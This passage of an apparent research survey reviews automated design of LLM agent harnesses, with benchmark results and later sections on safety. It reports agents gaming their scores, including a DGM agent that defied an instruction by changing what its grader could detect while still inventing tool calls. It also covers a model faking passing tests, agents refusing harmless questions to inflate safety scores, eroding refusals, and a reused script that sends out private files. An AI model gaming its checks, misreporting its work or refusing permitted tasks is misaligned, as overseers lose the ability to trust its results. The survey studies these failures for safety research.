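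b_t = b_min + (b_max − b_min) · ½(1 + cos(πt/T)), rounded to a whole number

The search on Terminal-Bench 2.1 lasts 20 rounds, with b_max set to 4 and b_min to 1. A late candidate usually contains a single edit, so its score shows whether that edit helped. The designer also sees the results of all earlier edits, including rejected ones. If the score stalls for three rounds, the program reserves one of the next round's two candidates for a part of the harness that no earlier candidate has changed.

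Before any test, a critic (a separate model call) reads the changed code. It rejects code that does nothing or that contains task names, answers or other content specific to the benchmark.

The program then tests the remaining candidates and compares any gain with the noise in the scores. To measure the noise, Xia and colleagues ran the unchanged harness several times. On Terminal-Bench, they set the margin at three passes out of 178 attempts. A candidate cannot score more than this margin below the best result so far. If it gains more than the margin, it may use 10% more tokens than the current harness, plus 25% for each additional pass. With seven more passes, the allowance is

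10% + 7 · 25% = 185%

The program accepted one candidate that gained seven passes and used 130% more tokens. It rejected a similar candidate that gained only three passes, which is within the noise, and used 26% more tokens.

Finally, a pruner looks for parts of the harness where recent edits have brought no gain, and the designer gets instructions to remove them.

#### Results of RRSI

Each search used one benchmark, and Xia and colleagues then ran the final harness unchanged on others.

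| Model | Benchmark in the search | Gain | Out-of-distribution benchmark | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | +6.0 | SWE-bench Verified | +1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Harvey LAB | +1.1 | JobBench | +4.7 |
| | | | GDPval | +3.5 |
| | | | APEX-Agents | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | EngDesign | +4.9 | Frontier-Eng | +4.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | +14.1 | SWE-bench Verified | +2.2 |

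The size of the gain during the search did not reliably predict the gain elsewhere. The harness that gained 14.1 points in the Terminal-Bench search gained only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified, while the one that barely improved in the Harvey LAB search gained 4.7 on JobBench. Repeating the Harvey LAB search gave almost the same average on the three other office benchmarks (43.7, compared with 43.6 the first time), so the result was not due to one lucky search. Language models grade those benchmarks, but simulators grade the two engineering ones, so the gains do not come only from writing answers that language models grade highly.

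To find out which limits mattered, Xia and colleagues removed them in two groups.

| Version | Harvey LAB, search tasks | Average on three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Search without any of the limits | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Without limits on proposals | 90.7 | 41.9 | 2.69 million |
| Without limits on acceptance | 91.5 | 41.0 | 3.59 million |
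| Full RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The limits on acceptance added 2.6 points on the other benchmarks and kept token use down. The limits on proposals added 1.7 points. The experiment does not separate the critic's effect from the pruner's, but judging from the logs, the critic seems to have rejected very little. In the Terminal-Bench search, it reviewed 38 candidates and rejected one, because the designer had mislabelled which part of the harness it was changing. The critic may still have discouraged the designer from writing rules for single tasks.

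In the Harvey LAB search, the program accepted only four of 32 candidate edits. All four make the agent check its work before it finishes. One has the agent judge whether the document covers everything in enough depth, and the others use short programs to read the file back and report problems, such as a source figure missing from it. These checks are useful for almost any office task. They also take extra computation, which Xia and colleagues acknowledge accounts for part of the gain.

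Other systems have also improved results on tasks far from those in their searches. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), some of the largest gains came on a weather forecasting benchmark, although the search had included nothing similar. In *TransHarness* (2026), a search on a separate set of tasks improved the results of strong coding models on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The method adds interventions that act only in particular situations, which reduces the risk of disrupting runs that are going well.

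### Writing a good harness and profiting from one

An agent's score improves only if the designer writes a useful change and the task-solving model uses it. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu et al., 2026) measured these two skills separately by pairing different designers with different task-solving models.

The study used seven designer models, from the small Qwen3.5-9B to Claude Opus 4.6, and six task-solving models. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas (which tests tool use on real servers) and SkillsBench (which tests the use of written skills). The designers could edit skills, and on MCP-Atlas they could also edit prompts and memories, but they could not change the rest of the harness. Tasks arrived in batches, and after the agent attempted each batch, the designer read the records of those attempts.

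Let gain(f, e) be the improvement in model f's score when designer e revises its harness. The two measures are

updating(e) = average of gain(f, e) over three task-solving models

benefit(f) = highest gain(f, e) among three designers

The gains differed surprisingly little between designers. On each benchmark, the best and the worst designer were at most 3.1 points apart, and no designer was best on all three. Qwen3-235B came first on SWE-bench Verified with an average gain of 8.2 points but last on MCP-Atlas with 0.6. On SkillsBench, the 9-billion-parameter model's revisions raised the score by 3.8 points and Opus 4.6's by 2.3. In one SkillsBench task, the agent repeatedly failed to filter a data set for a certain type of event. Both designers wrote a skill with essentially the same steps, and either skill fixed the problem.

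The gains varied much more across the task-solving models. The table shows each model's score with the starting harness and its largest gain, in points.

| Task-solving model | SkillsBench | MCP-Atlas | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0, +5.8 | 3.6, +1.0 | 3.6, +4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.7, +1.1 | 25.0, +4.3 | 20.7, +19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0, +7.0 | 28.0, +7.0 | 26.2, +15.8 |
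| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.8, +15.1 | 42.4, +3.6 | 66.0, +2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.4, +3.5 | 54.0, +3.2 | 73.2, +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.6, +5.8 | 61.0, +3.6 | 74.2, +2.6 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that mid-range models benefit most, while weak models benefit little and strong ones have less room to improve. The SWE-bench Verified results fit this well, but the SkillsBench results fit it poorly, since the weakest model there gained as much as Opus 4.6 and more than Sonnet 4.6. Taking the highest of three gains also inflates every figure somewhat, because it favors gains that are partly due to chance.

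The run records from SkillsBench show how a weak model can fail to benefit from a good harness. Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6. In one run it identified the right skill but put the request to load it inside a larger command, so the harness did not recognise it. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Opus did, but followed them in only 35% of those runs, compared with 76% for Opus. Weak models also follow a skill less closely as a run goes on. A language model rated how closely each agent followed its skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen3-32B fell from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end, while Opus fell only from 0.89 to 0.80.

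Lin and colleagues recommend spending money on a strong task-solving model rather than a strong designer. That advice is reasonable for the kind of edit they studied, but the choice of designer mattered a great deal in Xu's experiment, where the designers rewrote code. Even a small model can summarise a procedure it has seen work, but changing how a harness manages its history without breaking anything is probably harder.

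### How well current models design harnesses

In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared nine designers, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model inside every agent. Each designer started from a simple loop with a shell tool and had up to 20 rounds, 1,000 steps and 48 hours to improve it. Designers could test their agents on 160 tasks, and the final score came from 448 others. The table shows the best three designers, the worst one and two reference harnesses.

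| Designer | Web search | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting harness) | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| Human engineers | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

The best designers nearly matched a combination of harnesses that engineers had built for each kind of work. About four fifths of Sol's gain came from web search, where the starting harness had no search tool and adding one made an obvious difference. Office work improved much less, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the designers struggled to discover the specialised procedures it requires. On general tasks, Sol's harness beat the engineers' by 3.1 points, a difference of only two tasks out of 64.

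Huang and colleagues' choice of tasks may favour some designers. They kept tasks on which better harnesses tended to score higher, judging this with harnesses designed by Sol, Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Sol, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 then took the top three places. The selection also makes harness design look more important than it would be on ordinary tasks. The ranking is based on only one run per designer.

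Better designs also cost more. Sol's run cost over $500, while GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max each cost less than $40. Several designers found their best version early and then made it worse. Even Sol tended to react to overall scores without working out why runs had failed. When changes for one kind of task interfered with another, Sol gave each kind its own prompts and tools instead of finding a design that worked for both.

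#### Building a harness from almost nothing

In *HarnessDev*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models a harder starting point, with code that could parse replies and register tools but had no execution loop and scored zero on every benchmark. When each model ran inside the harness it had built, Opus 4.8 scored 67.8 overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro 55.6 and GPT-5.5 55.1, compared with 86.2 for the reference harnesses built by people. Opus did slightly better than the reference on writing and clearly better on data analysis, but it answered only 52.4% of the questions in the research benchmark BrowseComp, compared with 92.2% for the reference.

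These scores reflect both how well a model designs a harness and how well it solves tasks. Wu and colleagues therefore also ran every harness with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model inside it. Opus's harness fell from 69.3% to 33.0% on a set of software repairs. Part of that drop may be because Gemini is worse at the repairs, and part because the harness suits Opus. But Qwen 3.7 Max's research harness improved from 32.3% to 49.9% with Gemini.

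The models then had ten rounds to improve their harnesses using feedback from a visible set of tasks. The table shows the gains in points for four of the models.

| Designer | Visible tasks | Held-out tasks, own model inside | Held-out tasks, Gemini inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +13.9 | +1.4 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +13.4 | +3.2 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | +5.9 | +3.8 | −10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 | +2.7 |

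The larger a designer's visible gains, the less it kept on held-out tasks, as the first two columns show. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but overfitting would produce this pattern. The designers were also bad at recognising their best work, since only two of the nine versions they declared final did best on held-out tasks.

#### Which tasks improve, and at what cost to others

In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents as designers on five benchmarks, with the older GPT-4.1 mini inside the harness. The best designer, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised the average score from 50% to 61%. All the clear gains were on tasks that benefit from tools. The score rose from 7% to 26% on GAIA, which asks questions that take several steps to answer, and from 38% to 55% on simulated customer service for a shop. Scores on science and math questions hardly improved,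 even when the designer could run four times as many tests. Jwalapuram and colleagues also had trouble beating a majority vote on such questions.

The same Claude model in plain Claude Code reached only 53%. The better result came from a purpose-built agent with tools for reading run records and a collection of common agent designs, so a designer's own harness matters too. After the first round of edits, the purpose-built agent changed prompts more than half the time. Ursekar and colleagues think designers return to prompt edits when more ambitious changes fail.

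In one of these searches, a change that helped on one benchmark hurt on another. The designer added a tool that checks answers in several steps, and the agent solved five more of 87 GAIA questions. But it got eight fewer of 45 right on SimpleQA, which asks for single facts, because the extra checks hindered it.

Transfer between models varied just as much. A customer service harness that Sonnet 4.5 designed for GPT-4.1 mini raised GPT-4.1's score from 55% to 79% and Sonnet 4.5's own from 59% to 81%. But a GAIA harness that Sonnet 4.5 designed lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 26% to 21%. A harness that helps one model therefore needs retesting before it is used with another.

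### Whether stronger models need less of a harness

If a harness mainly corrects a model's mistakes, it should become less useful as models improve. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) supports this view with harness searches across several programming languages and models. A search adds the working habits that the task requires and the model lacks, and the gain is larger where the model makes more mistakes from lacking them. For example, a model that always runs the tests before it stops doesn't need a harness that reminds it to.

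Huang and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with weaker and stronger models inside the agent, which gives a fairly direct test.

| Model inside the agent | Score in starting harness | Gain with Qwen3.7-Max as designer | Gain with GLM-5.2 as designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.9 | +14.0 | +15.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.7 | +11.8 | +13.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38.0 | +4.7 | +10.4 |

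The gains are smaller for models with higher scores, but those models also have fewer points left to gain. With GLM-5.2 as designer, the gains are 18%, 20% and 17% of the points missing at the start, which is nearly constant. With Qwen3.7-Max as designer, they are 16%, 17% and 8%. The 8% is low because the new harness lowered GLM-5.2's score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9, which is a design failure rather than a sign that the model needed no help.

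Other experiments found larger gains for stronger models. In *Evo-Harness* (2026), three versions of Claude Opus gained between 3.7 and 4.5 points on the benchmark CL-Bench, while Kimi-K2.5 gained 1.1 and GPT-OSS 0.8. When Xia and colleagues moved a harness from Gemini 3.5 Flash to the much weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the gain on Terminal-Bench fell from 14.1 points to 3.4. A harness can't help much with tasks the model can't solve even when everything around it works.

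Task length may explain part of the disagreement. Shah and Kathrotia observe that on short problems, extra structure mostly makes up for the limitations of weaker models. On work that spans a whole software project, it helps strong models more, because they can use planning, saved state and checks to finish jobs they could not finish without them.

Direct comparisons of simple and elaborate harnesses on recent models often show modest but not negligible differences. With recent GPT models, Codex leads Terminus 2 by about five points on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard and led Xu's 49-line seed by about four. The difference was much larger on Claw-SWE-Bench, a comparison of coding harnesses. According to *Doc2Harness* (2026), the choice of harness there shifted scores by 27.4 points, almost as much as the choice of model (29.4). But one very poor harness is enough to make such a range large.

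Better training can replace a harness's reminders and checks, but code outside the model still has to run commands, keep files between sessions, and start other agents and wait for their results. That code can be short, since a shell lets a capable model run programs and keep notes in files. But leaving things out of the harness can still hurt performance a lot. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GLM-5.2 scored 18.0 on web search in the starting harness and 38.3 in one designed by Qwen3.7-Max.

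## High scores that miss the goal, and the safety of designed agents

A harness that does not overfit can still score well without doing what the measure was meant to capture, which *Darwin Gödel Machine* calls objective hacking. Adding test tasks doesn't expose this, because the new tasks are scored with the same flawed measure.

An agent can score well without meeting the goal even if nobody intends it. The outer program favours candidates with high scores. An edit can raise the score by improving the agent or by changing something else that the score depends on, and the program treats both alike. Suppose one edit in 50 happens to exploit a gap in the measure and gets full marks. A search over 80 candidates will then produce at least one such agent with a probability of 1 − 0.98^80, or about 80%, and no candidate without the exploit can outrank it.

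### A perfect score without a repair

Zhang and colleagues ran into this when they used the DGM to repair a fault in its own agents. When the history grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. It once reported that six tests had passed, although it had not run any.

Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks, and its final score was the average of its task scores. On each task, it could score up to 1 for keeping invented tool use out of its run record. If the record contained no invented tool use, the agent could score up to 2, depending on whether every call to Claude used a tool.

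In 150 iterations, the search produced two promising agents. One scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls, which made invented calls easier to recognise, and later versions removed the invented text from the model's replies. This repair is partial because Claude still produces the text. The other agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits but still invented tool calls. Its last edit, made against an explicit instruction, changed what the scoring code could detect rather than how the agent behaved.

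The agents could not see the scoring code while they edited themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that objective hacking was more frequent when the code was visible, though they give no rates. Hiding the code seems to help, but the agent that scored 2.0 emerged anyway.

The same thing can happen when a language model does the grading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a revised prompt that raised the score a language model gave an agent but did not change the agent's precision at finding defects.

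### An audit of published runs

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) looked for misleading edits in the published runs of several systems. Its auditor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the code change from each iteration and flagged edits that compromised how the system runs, scores, selects or records agents.

| System | Iterations with a flagged edit | Flagged edits inherited by the final best agent |
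|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | 84.6% | Not traceable |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

These figures do not mean that most iterations involved cheating, because the definition also covers honest mistakes, such as attributing a result to the wrong version, and counts edits whether or not they helped the agent's score. In a test with planted edits, the auditor located 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. With that false-alarm rate, if a change contains ten harmless edits and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one being flagged is 1 − 0.937^10, or 48%.

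The last column is more worrying than the first because some edits flagged in the first ten iterations of the DGM and hyperagent runs were still part of the best agent at the end, 80 to 100 iterations later. A search doesn't select against a bad edit unless the edit lowers the score. AFlow probably does better because its runs are short and its designer can change less of the code.

### Safety that the score leaves out

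A score that counts solved tasks also doesn't measure whether an agent refuses harmful requests. If a safeguard takes extra steps or makes the agent decline work, removing it can raise the score. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, gives a hypothetical example in which an agent loses 1% of its safety compliance per generation and keeps 0.99^50, or about 60%, after 50 generations. Results from actual experiments are less uniform than this calculation.

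Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that change their weights, memory, tools or workflow. To test workflow changes, they ran AFlow for 20 rounds on HumanEval's coding exercises, with Qwen2.5-72B as the agent's model. They then sent requests for harmful code to the starting and final workflows. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

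The final workflow, which looks harmless, writes three solutions and has a model call choose among them. Shao and colleagues found that this call tends to choose the more detailed solution, which for a harmful request can be the more dangerous one. Making three attempts may also lower the refusal rate. If each attempt had an independent 36.3% chance of ending in refusal, all three would do so only 4.8% of the time (0.363³), which is close to the observed rate. But three replies to the same request are usually similar, so this can't be the whole explanation. Adding a safety instruction to the choosing step raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

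Memory had a similar effect. A coding agent with Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, summarising strategies from its past attempts. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of harmful requests, down from 99.4%. Telling it to treat the memories as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9%. In a simulated customer service job, another agent behaved safely for more than 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn good ratings, and its safety had fallen sharply by round 60.

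### Searching for safety and capability together

One remedy is to include safety in the score. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) does this for multi-agent harnesses. Its search starts with the same seven hand-made agents as earlier work on Meta Agent Search. In each generation, the program groups agents with similar code. Within each group, it keeps an agent unless another beats it on one objective and does at least as well on the other. The designer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then modifies one of the remaining agents or combines two.

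The search can maximise capability alone, or maximise it while also maximising or minimising safety. To measure safety, Rosser and Foerster gave the agents prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and had a language model judge the replies. They ran the two-objective search separately on three capability benchmarks, for 20 generations each. The table shows the best overall agent from each run.

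| Capability benchmark | Best starting agent's capability | New agent's capability | New agent's safety | New agent's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | 32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

Two runs more than doubled the safest starting agent's safety score of 40.8, and the third raised it by a fifth. The average improvement is the 79.4% that Rosser and Foerster report. They also state that capability held steady or improved. This is true of the MMLU and GPQA agents, but the DROP agent scored 16 points lower on capability than the best starting agent. A different agent from the DROP run scored 79.0 on capability but only 46.4 on safety.

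The search also produced agents that exploited the safety measure. One agent from the GPQA run scored 95.2 on safety but only 49.6 on helpfulness, where the starting agents scored between 85 and 88. Rosser and Foerster found that such agents can score well on safety by giving a stock refusal to questions outside their domain, so they excluded these agents when choosing the best ones. *MoMHa* (2026) builds a similar correction into the score itself, which is the average of the rate of refusing unsafe requests and the rate of complying with harmless ones. An agent that refuses everything therefore scores 0.5, the same as one that refuses nothing.

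When Rosser and Foerster searched for capability alone, safety rose slightly, in contrast to the AFlow result. A search that ignores safety therefore does not always reduce it. The effect may depend on which design the search happens to find. The search that deliberately minimised safety produced an agent that gave harmful answers 81.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the worst starting agent, a difference within the margin of error.

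### Measurements from 2026

Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, studied whether coding agents write programs that both work and resist attack. Security improved only marginally when the search optimized for working code alone, and much more when security was an objective of its own. Better harnesses often improved both on these benchmarks, so the two goals rarely conflicted.

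In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents save harmful procedures as skills and reuse them later. They tested 21 combinations of four agents and several methods of writing skills. Each agent worked through malicious tasks mixed with related harmless ones. The researchers then cleared everything except the saved skills and gave the agent three harmless tasks. All 21 combinations had saved unsafe skills, and in 15 the harm carried over into the harmless tasks. In one example, a user had asked for a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address. Much later, the agent produced it again when asked for the standard scripts.

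Mao and colleagues chose the malicious tasks because these leave reusable traces, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. Skills made the agents more useful in 15 combinations and more harmful on malicious tasks in 17, so judging a method by usefulness alone would hide the problem. Checking skills both when the agent saves them and when it retrieves them reduced harm in the later tasks from 21.3% to 4.0% in the setup where the researchers tested it.

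*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that stored examples of completed tasks made agents less safe, while stored refusals made them turn down harmless work. Mixing the two kinds of examples gave a compromise between safety and willingness to do harmless work.

A search aimed directly at safety can do better. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) designs protective code for a particular model and kind of work. It was tested on AgentDojo, which measures whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. The code achieved 82.8% utility with no successful attacks, twice the utility of CaMeL, an expert-designed defence that also stopped every attack.

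### Whether readable code makes agents safer

When the model is frozen, a search changes only files that people can read. They can compare each new agent with its parent line by line and undo harmful edits, which nobody can do with billions of retrained weights. Robeyns and colleagues regard this oversight as a key safeguard for SICA, their self-editing agent, but as clearly inadequate on its own for systems that also update their weights. The DGM's archive records which edit produced each agent, and Zhang and colleagues could trace the false perfect score to a single change.

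In small experiments, the code is still short enough to review. After seven iterations, the harness in Xu's first run with GPT-5.6 Sol had 524 lines, which an engineer could read in an afternoon. But a DGM run creates 80 agents, and to check the whole search, a reviewer would have to read many more edits than the final agent contains. Shah and Kathrotia warn that instruction files tend to grow without anyone cleaning them up. Zhang and colleagues expect that repeated edits could eventually make an agent's logic too complex to understand.

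People can also miss plainly visible problems, as Hu and colleagues missed the scrambled feedback in their best ARC agent. Language models can help with the reading, but they are not reliable enough to replace other checks. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol located the most planted edits but still missed 13% of them and flagged 9% of the harmless edits.

A deeper problem is that the code determines only part of an agent's behaviour. The rest depends on how the model responds to the code, which a reviewer can't tell by reading it. AFlow's workflow, for example, looked innocuous. Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much two harnesses differed in their code and how much they differed in their scores on the objectives. Ren and colleagues, whose method ELITE selects edits by reading them, likewise note that inspecting the code does not establish what an agent can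 do.

Reviewing edits one at a time can also miss edits that are unsafe only in combination. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested pairs in which each edit was safe and useful alone. In their example, one edit adds Bob to a group that may use stored bank accounts, and another saves the details of a bank account. Each is harmless without the other. On AgentDojo, 22 of 157 pairs (14%) led to unsafe behaviour, compared with 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) on a broader benchmark. Of 138 sets of three edits on AgentDojo, 15 were unsafe even though every pair within them was safe. A harness with 20 edits has 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, too many to test every time something changes.

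Readable code therefore seems more useful for finding the cause of a failure than for predicting one, but somebody still has to read it. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) points out that current safety frameworks schedule new assessments around model training, so a harness rewritten between two assessments may go unexamined.

### Precautions in the experiments

Zhang and colleagues ran every DGM agent in a sandbox with limited network access, to keep a faulty or harmful edit from affecting the host computer. Strict time limits stopped agents that got stuck or used too many resources. The agents could edit only their own Python code. The researchers monitored the changes, found no malicious behaviour, and did not deploy the resulting agents. These measures limit the damage an agent can do during the search, but they do not make its score more trustworthy.

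Other precautions protect the score from tampering. Shah and Kathrotia warn against leaving grading files where an agent can write to them. On its coding benchmarks, *Turbo Harness* (2026) runs the harness in one process and scores the result in another, so the harness has less opportunity to influence its score.

In Evo-Bench, the designers could see the expected answers to the validation tasks in order to diagnose failures. To keep those answers from the agents, Huang and colleagues gave each agent a fixed copy of the harness, a fresh workspace, and a version of the task without the answers or scoring information. The agent also could not read the designer's notes. A designer could still write an answer into the harness, but this would not help on the held-out tasks, which the agent attempted only after the design was final.

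In Xu's evaluations, the reference answers and grading tests entered the environment only after the agent had finished, so it could not read them while working. A script then searched the run records for suspicious behaviour, and other agents checked each flagged run. Runs with confirmed cheating would have scored zero, but there were none.

Some methods also test for safety before they accept an edit. *SafeEvolve* (2026) runs the old and new harnesses on the same tasks and rejects an edit that makes the agent less safe, less useful or worse at carrying out its work. It stores the evidence for each accepted edit and the information needed to undo it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends treating every edit like a change to safety-critical software, which includes testing it on tasks kept out of the search and releasing it gradually.

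Robeyns and colleagues suggest adding safety tests to the benchmarks that decide which agent makes the next edit. The search would then favor agents that preserve safeguards, but the over-refusing agents in *AgentBreeder* show that a search can exploit a safety score too. Researchers should therefore keep some safety tests out of the search, just as they hold out tasks to measure capability.

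## Whether the designer must itself be an agent

Those precautions apply to agents that somebody has decided to build. Some researchers would rather keep the most capable AI systems from being agents and have them only answer questions. This would achieve less if a system that only answers questions could still produce an agent.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system of this kind, called Scientist AI. They argue that to be a dangerous agent, an AI needs intelligence, affordances (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals. Its only action would be to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true, and it would keep no memory between queries. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn it into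 an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answers with external scaffolding and adding the results to the next query. They suggest having a second copy check questions and answers for risk and withhold dangerous answers. If such a system could also write the scaffolding, a user would need less skill to turn it into an agent.

### Four kinds of designer

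The designers built so far range from a model that writes a single reply to an agent that edits the code it runs on.

| Designer | Example | Who supplies the goal | Who selects among candidates | What persists between steps | What the product can do that the designer could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model call | MAS-GPT | The user, in a question | Nobody | Nothing | Make several model calls and combine the replies |
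| A model inside a fixed loop | Meta Agent Search | People, through the prompt and the benchmark | A program, by score | An archive of designs and scores | Run code and respond to the result |
| A coding agent | Meta-Harness | People, through instructions and the benchmark | A program, by score | Code, scores and run records in files | Nothing new in kind |
| An agent editing itself | Xu's experiment | People, through editing instructions | Nobody, since any version that runs replaces the last | The harness and the agent's notes | Finish tasks on which its predecessor crashed |

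MAS-GPT's functions are closer to fixed workflows than to agents that choose their own next step. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of an agent that comes from one call. It defines a meta-agent as "an LLM call whose output is itself an agent". In its system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a task description, along with any sample code, and writes a system prompt, a loop that handles tool calls, and code that extracts the answer. One agent made this way, running on gpt-oss-120b, picked the right criminal charge from 191 options in 13.5% of Chinese court cases. That is poor, but the agent worked, since random guesses would be right less than 1% of the time.

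The model in Meta Agent Search also only replies to prompts, and a single call to it is clearly not an agent. But the loop around it runs each design, stores its score, and adds both the design and the score to the next prompt. This is close to the procedure that would turn Scientist AI into an agent. The model produces each new design but doesn't control what happens next, so whether the search as a whole counts as an agent is a matter of degree.

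A coding agent has more freedom as a designer, because it chooses what to read and run. The designer in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* has access to a shell, the run records and correct fixes for the tasks used in the search, and it adds to a file of notes after each round. The harness it writes can intervene at any step of a run or replace the patch that the agent submits. The resulting agent doesn't gain a new kind of ability from this, since it and the designer are both models with a shell.

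Xu's agent starts every session with an empty history. It keeps what it has learned only in the harness code and in notes on which edits worked, which earlier judgements were wrong and what to try next. Since a model retains nothing between calls, the four designers differ mainly in what the surrounding code gives the model as input and what it lets the model do.

### From a reply to an agent

These systems support a short argument:

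1. The code of a harness is ordinary text, which a model can write in one reply.
2. Writing that reply takes no tools, no memory of earlier calls and no lasting goal.
3. When somebody runs the code, it calls a model repeatedly, carries out commands and feeds the results back until the task ends.
4. A model call that is not an agent can therefore produce an agent.

A model can almost certainly write enough code for a working agent in one reply. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven systems, divides a harness into seven subsystems and finds all of them in the roughly 100 lines of mini-SWE-agent. Its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of systems about a thousand times its size, though the scores come from different models and dates. The larger systems mostly add safety features, error recovery, cost control and ways to extend the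 system, none of which a designer needs to produce a working agent.

The claim that the reply requires no lasting goal is harder to establish. Bengio and colleagues hold that a model trained only to predict human text has no goals, but that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning typically give it some. The designers in these experiments have had such training, so they are not clear examples of systems without goals. Still, loops that call a model and run its commands are common in public code, and a model trained only to predict text could plausibly write one when completing a file.

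Scientist AI is less like these designers because it would return probabilities rather than free text. A user could still search for a harness by writing many candidate programs, or generating them with another system, and asking Scientist AI how likely each one is to work. Bengio and colleagues also plan a component that generates scientific experiments likely to be informative, and a similar component could presumably generate programs.

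A harness written by a model does nothing until a person or a program starts it, connects it to a model and gives it access to files and commands. In most of the experiments an outer program does this automatically, but a developer could require a check at that point. Checking the text alone would achieve little, because the code of a simple harness looks harmless and anyone who is refused a copy can download one. For a system like Scientist AI, who can call the model thousands of times in a loop and act on the replies probably matters more than who can get it to write the loop.

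With those qualifications, the designer does not have to be an agent. The harness supplies the agent's loop and tools, and the prompt supplies its task, so the designer needs none of these itself. The principle is older than AI agents. John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines, begun in the late 1940s and recounted in a survey by Ren and colleagues, separated the mechanism that builds a machine from the description it follows. Editing the description can lead to a more complex machine. In an agent, the harness code is the description, and the computer and the model carry it out. Whatever edits the description does not have to be able to do what the finished machine does.

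### Objections

The finished agent runs on an existing model, so the new code may only bring out abilities the model already had. That would explain why one model can score so differently in two harnesses, as *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) also found. Hebbar and colleagues similarly observe that harness edits mostly improve things like parsing and retries. These edits rarely add reasoning about a subject that the model could not have produced with the right prompt.

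The objection is mostly right about knowledge, but the code also lets the model act on what it knows, and a designer can add ability from outside the model. In the test on criminal charges, later versions of the agent's code included a conventional text classifier, a program that learns from labelled cases which strings of characters go with which charge. Accuracy rose from 13.5% to 50.0% with the same language model, gpt-oss-120b. Some of that gain must have come from the classifier rather than from ability the language model already had.

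People also wrote the outer loop and chose the goal in every one of these systems. Even Xu, who set out to minimise human design, chose the benchmarks and the rules for accepting a new version. The goal matters more than the loop, which is another short program that a model could write. A person still has to state the goal, although the agent then works out the steps without further instructions. This requirement does little to prevent misuse, because a person with a harmful goal can state it. But it counts against a more alarming reading of the results, since none of these experiments shows a model producing an agent that nobody asked for.

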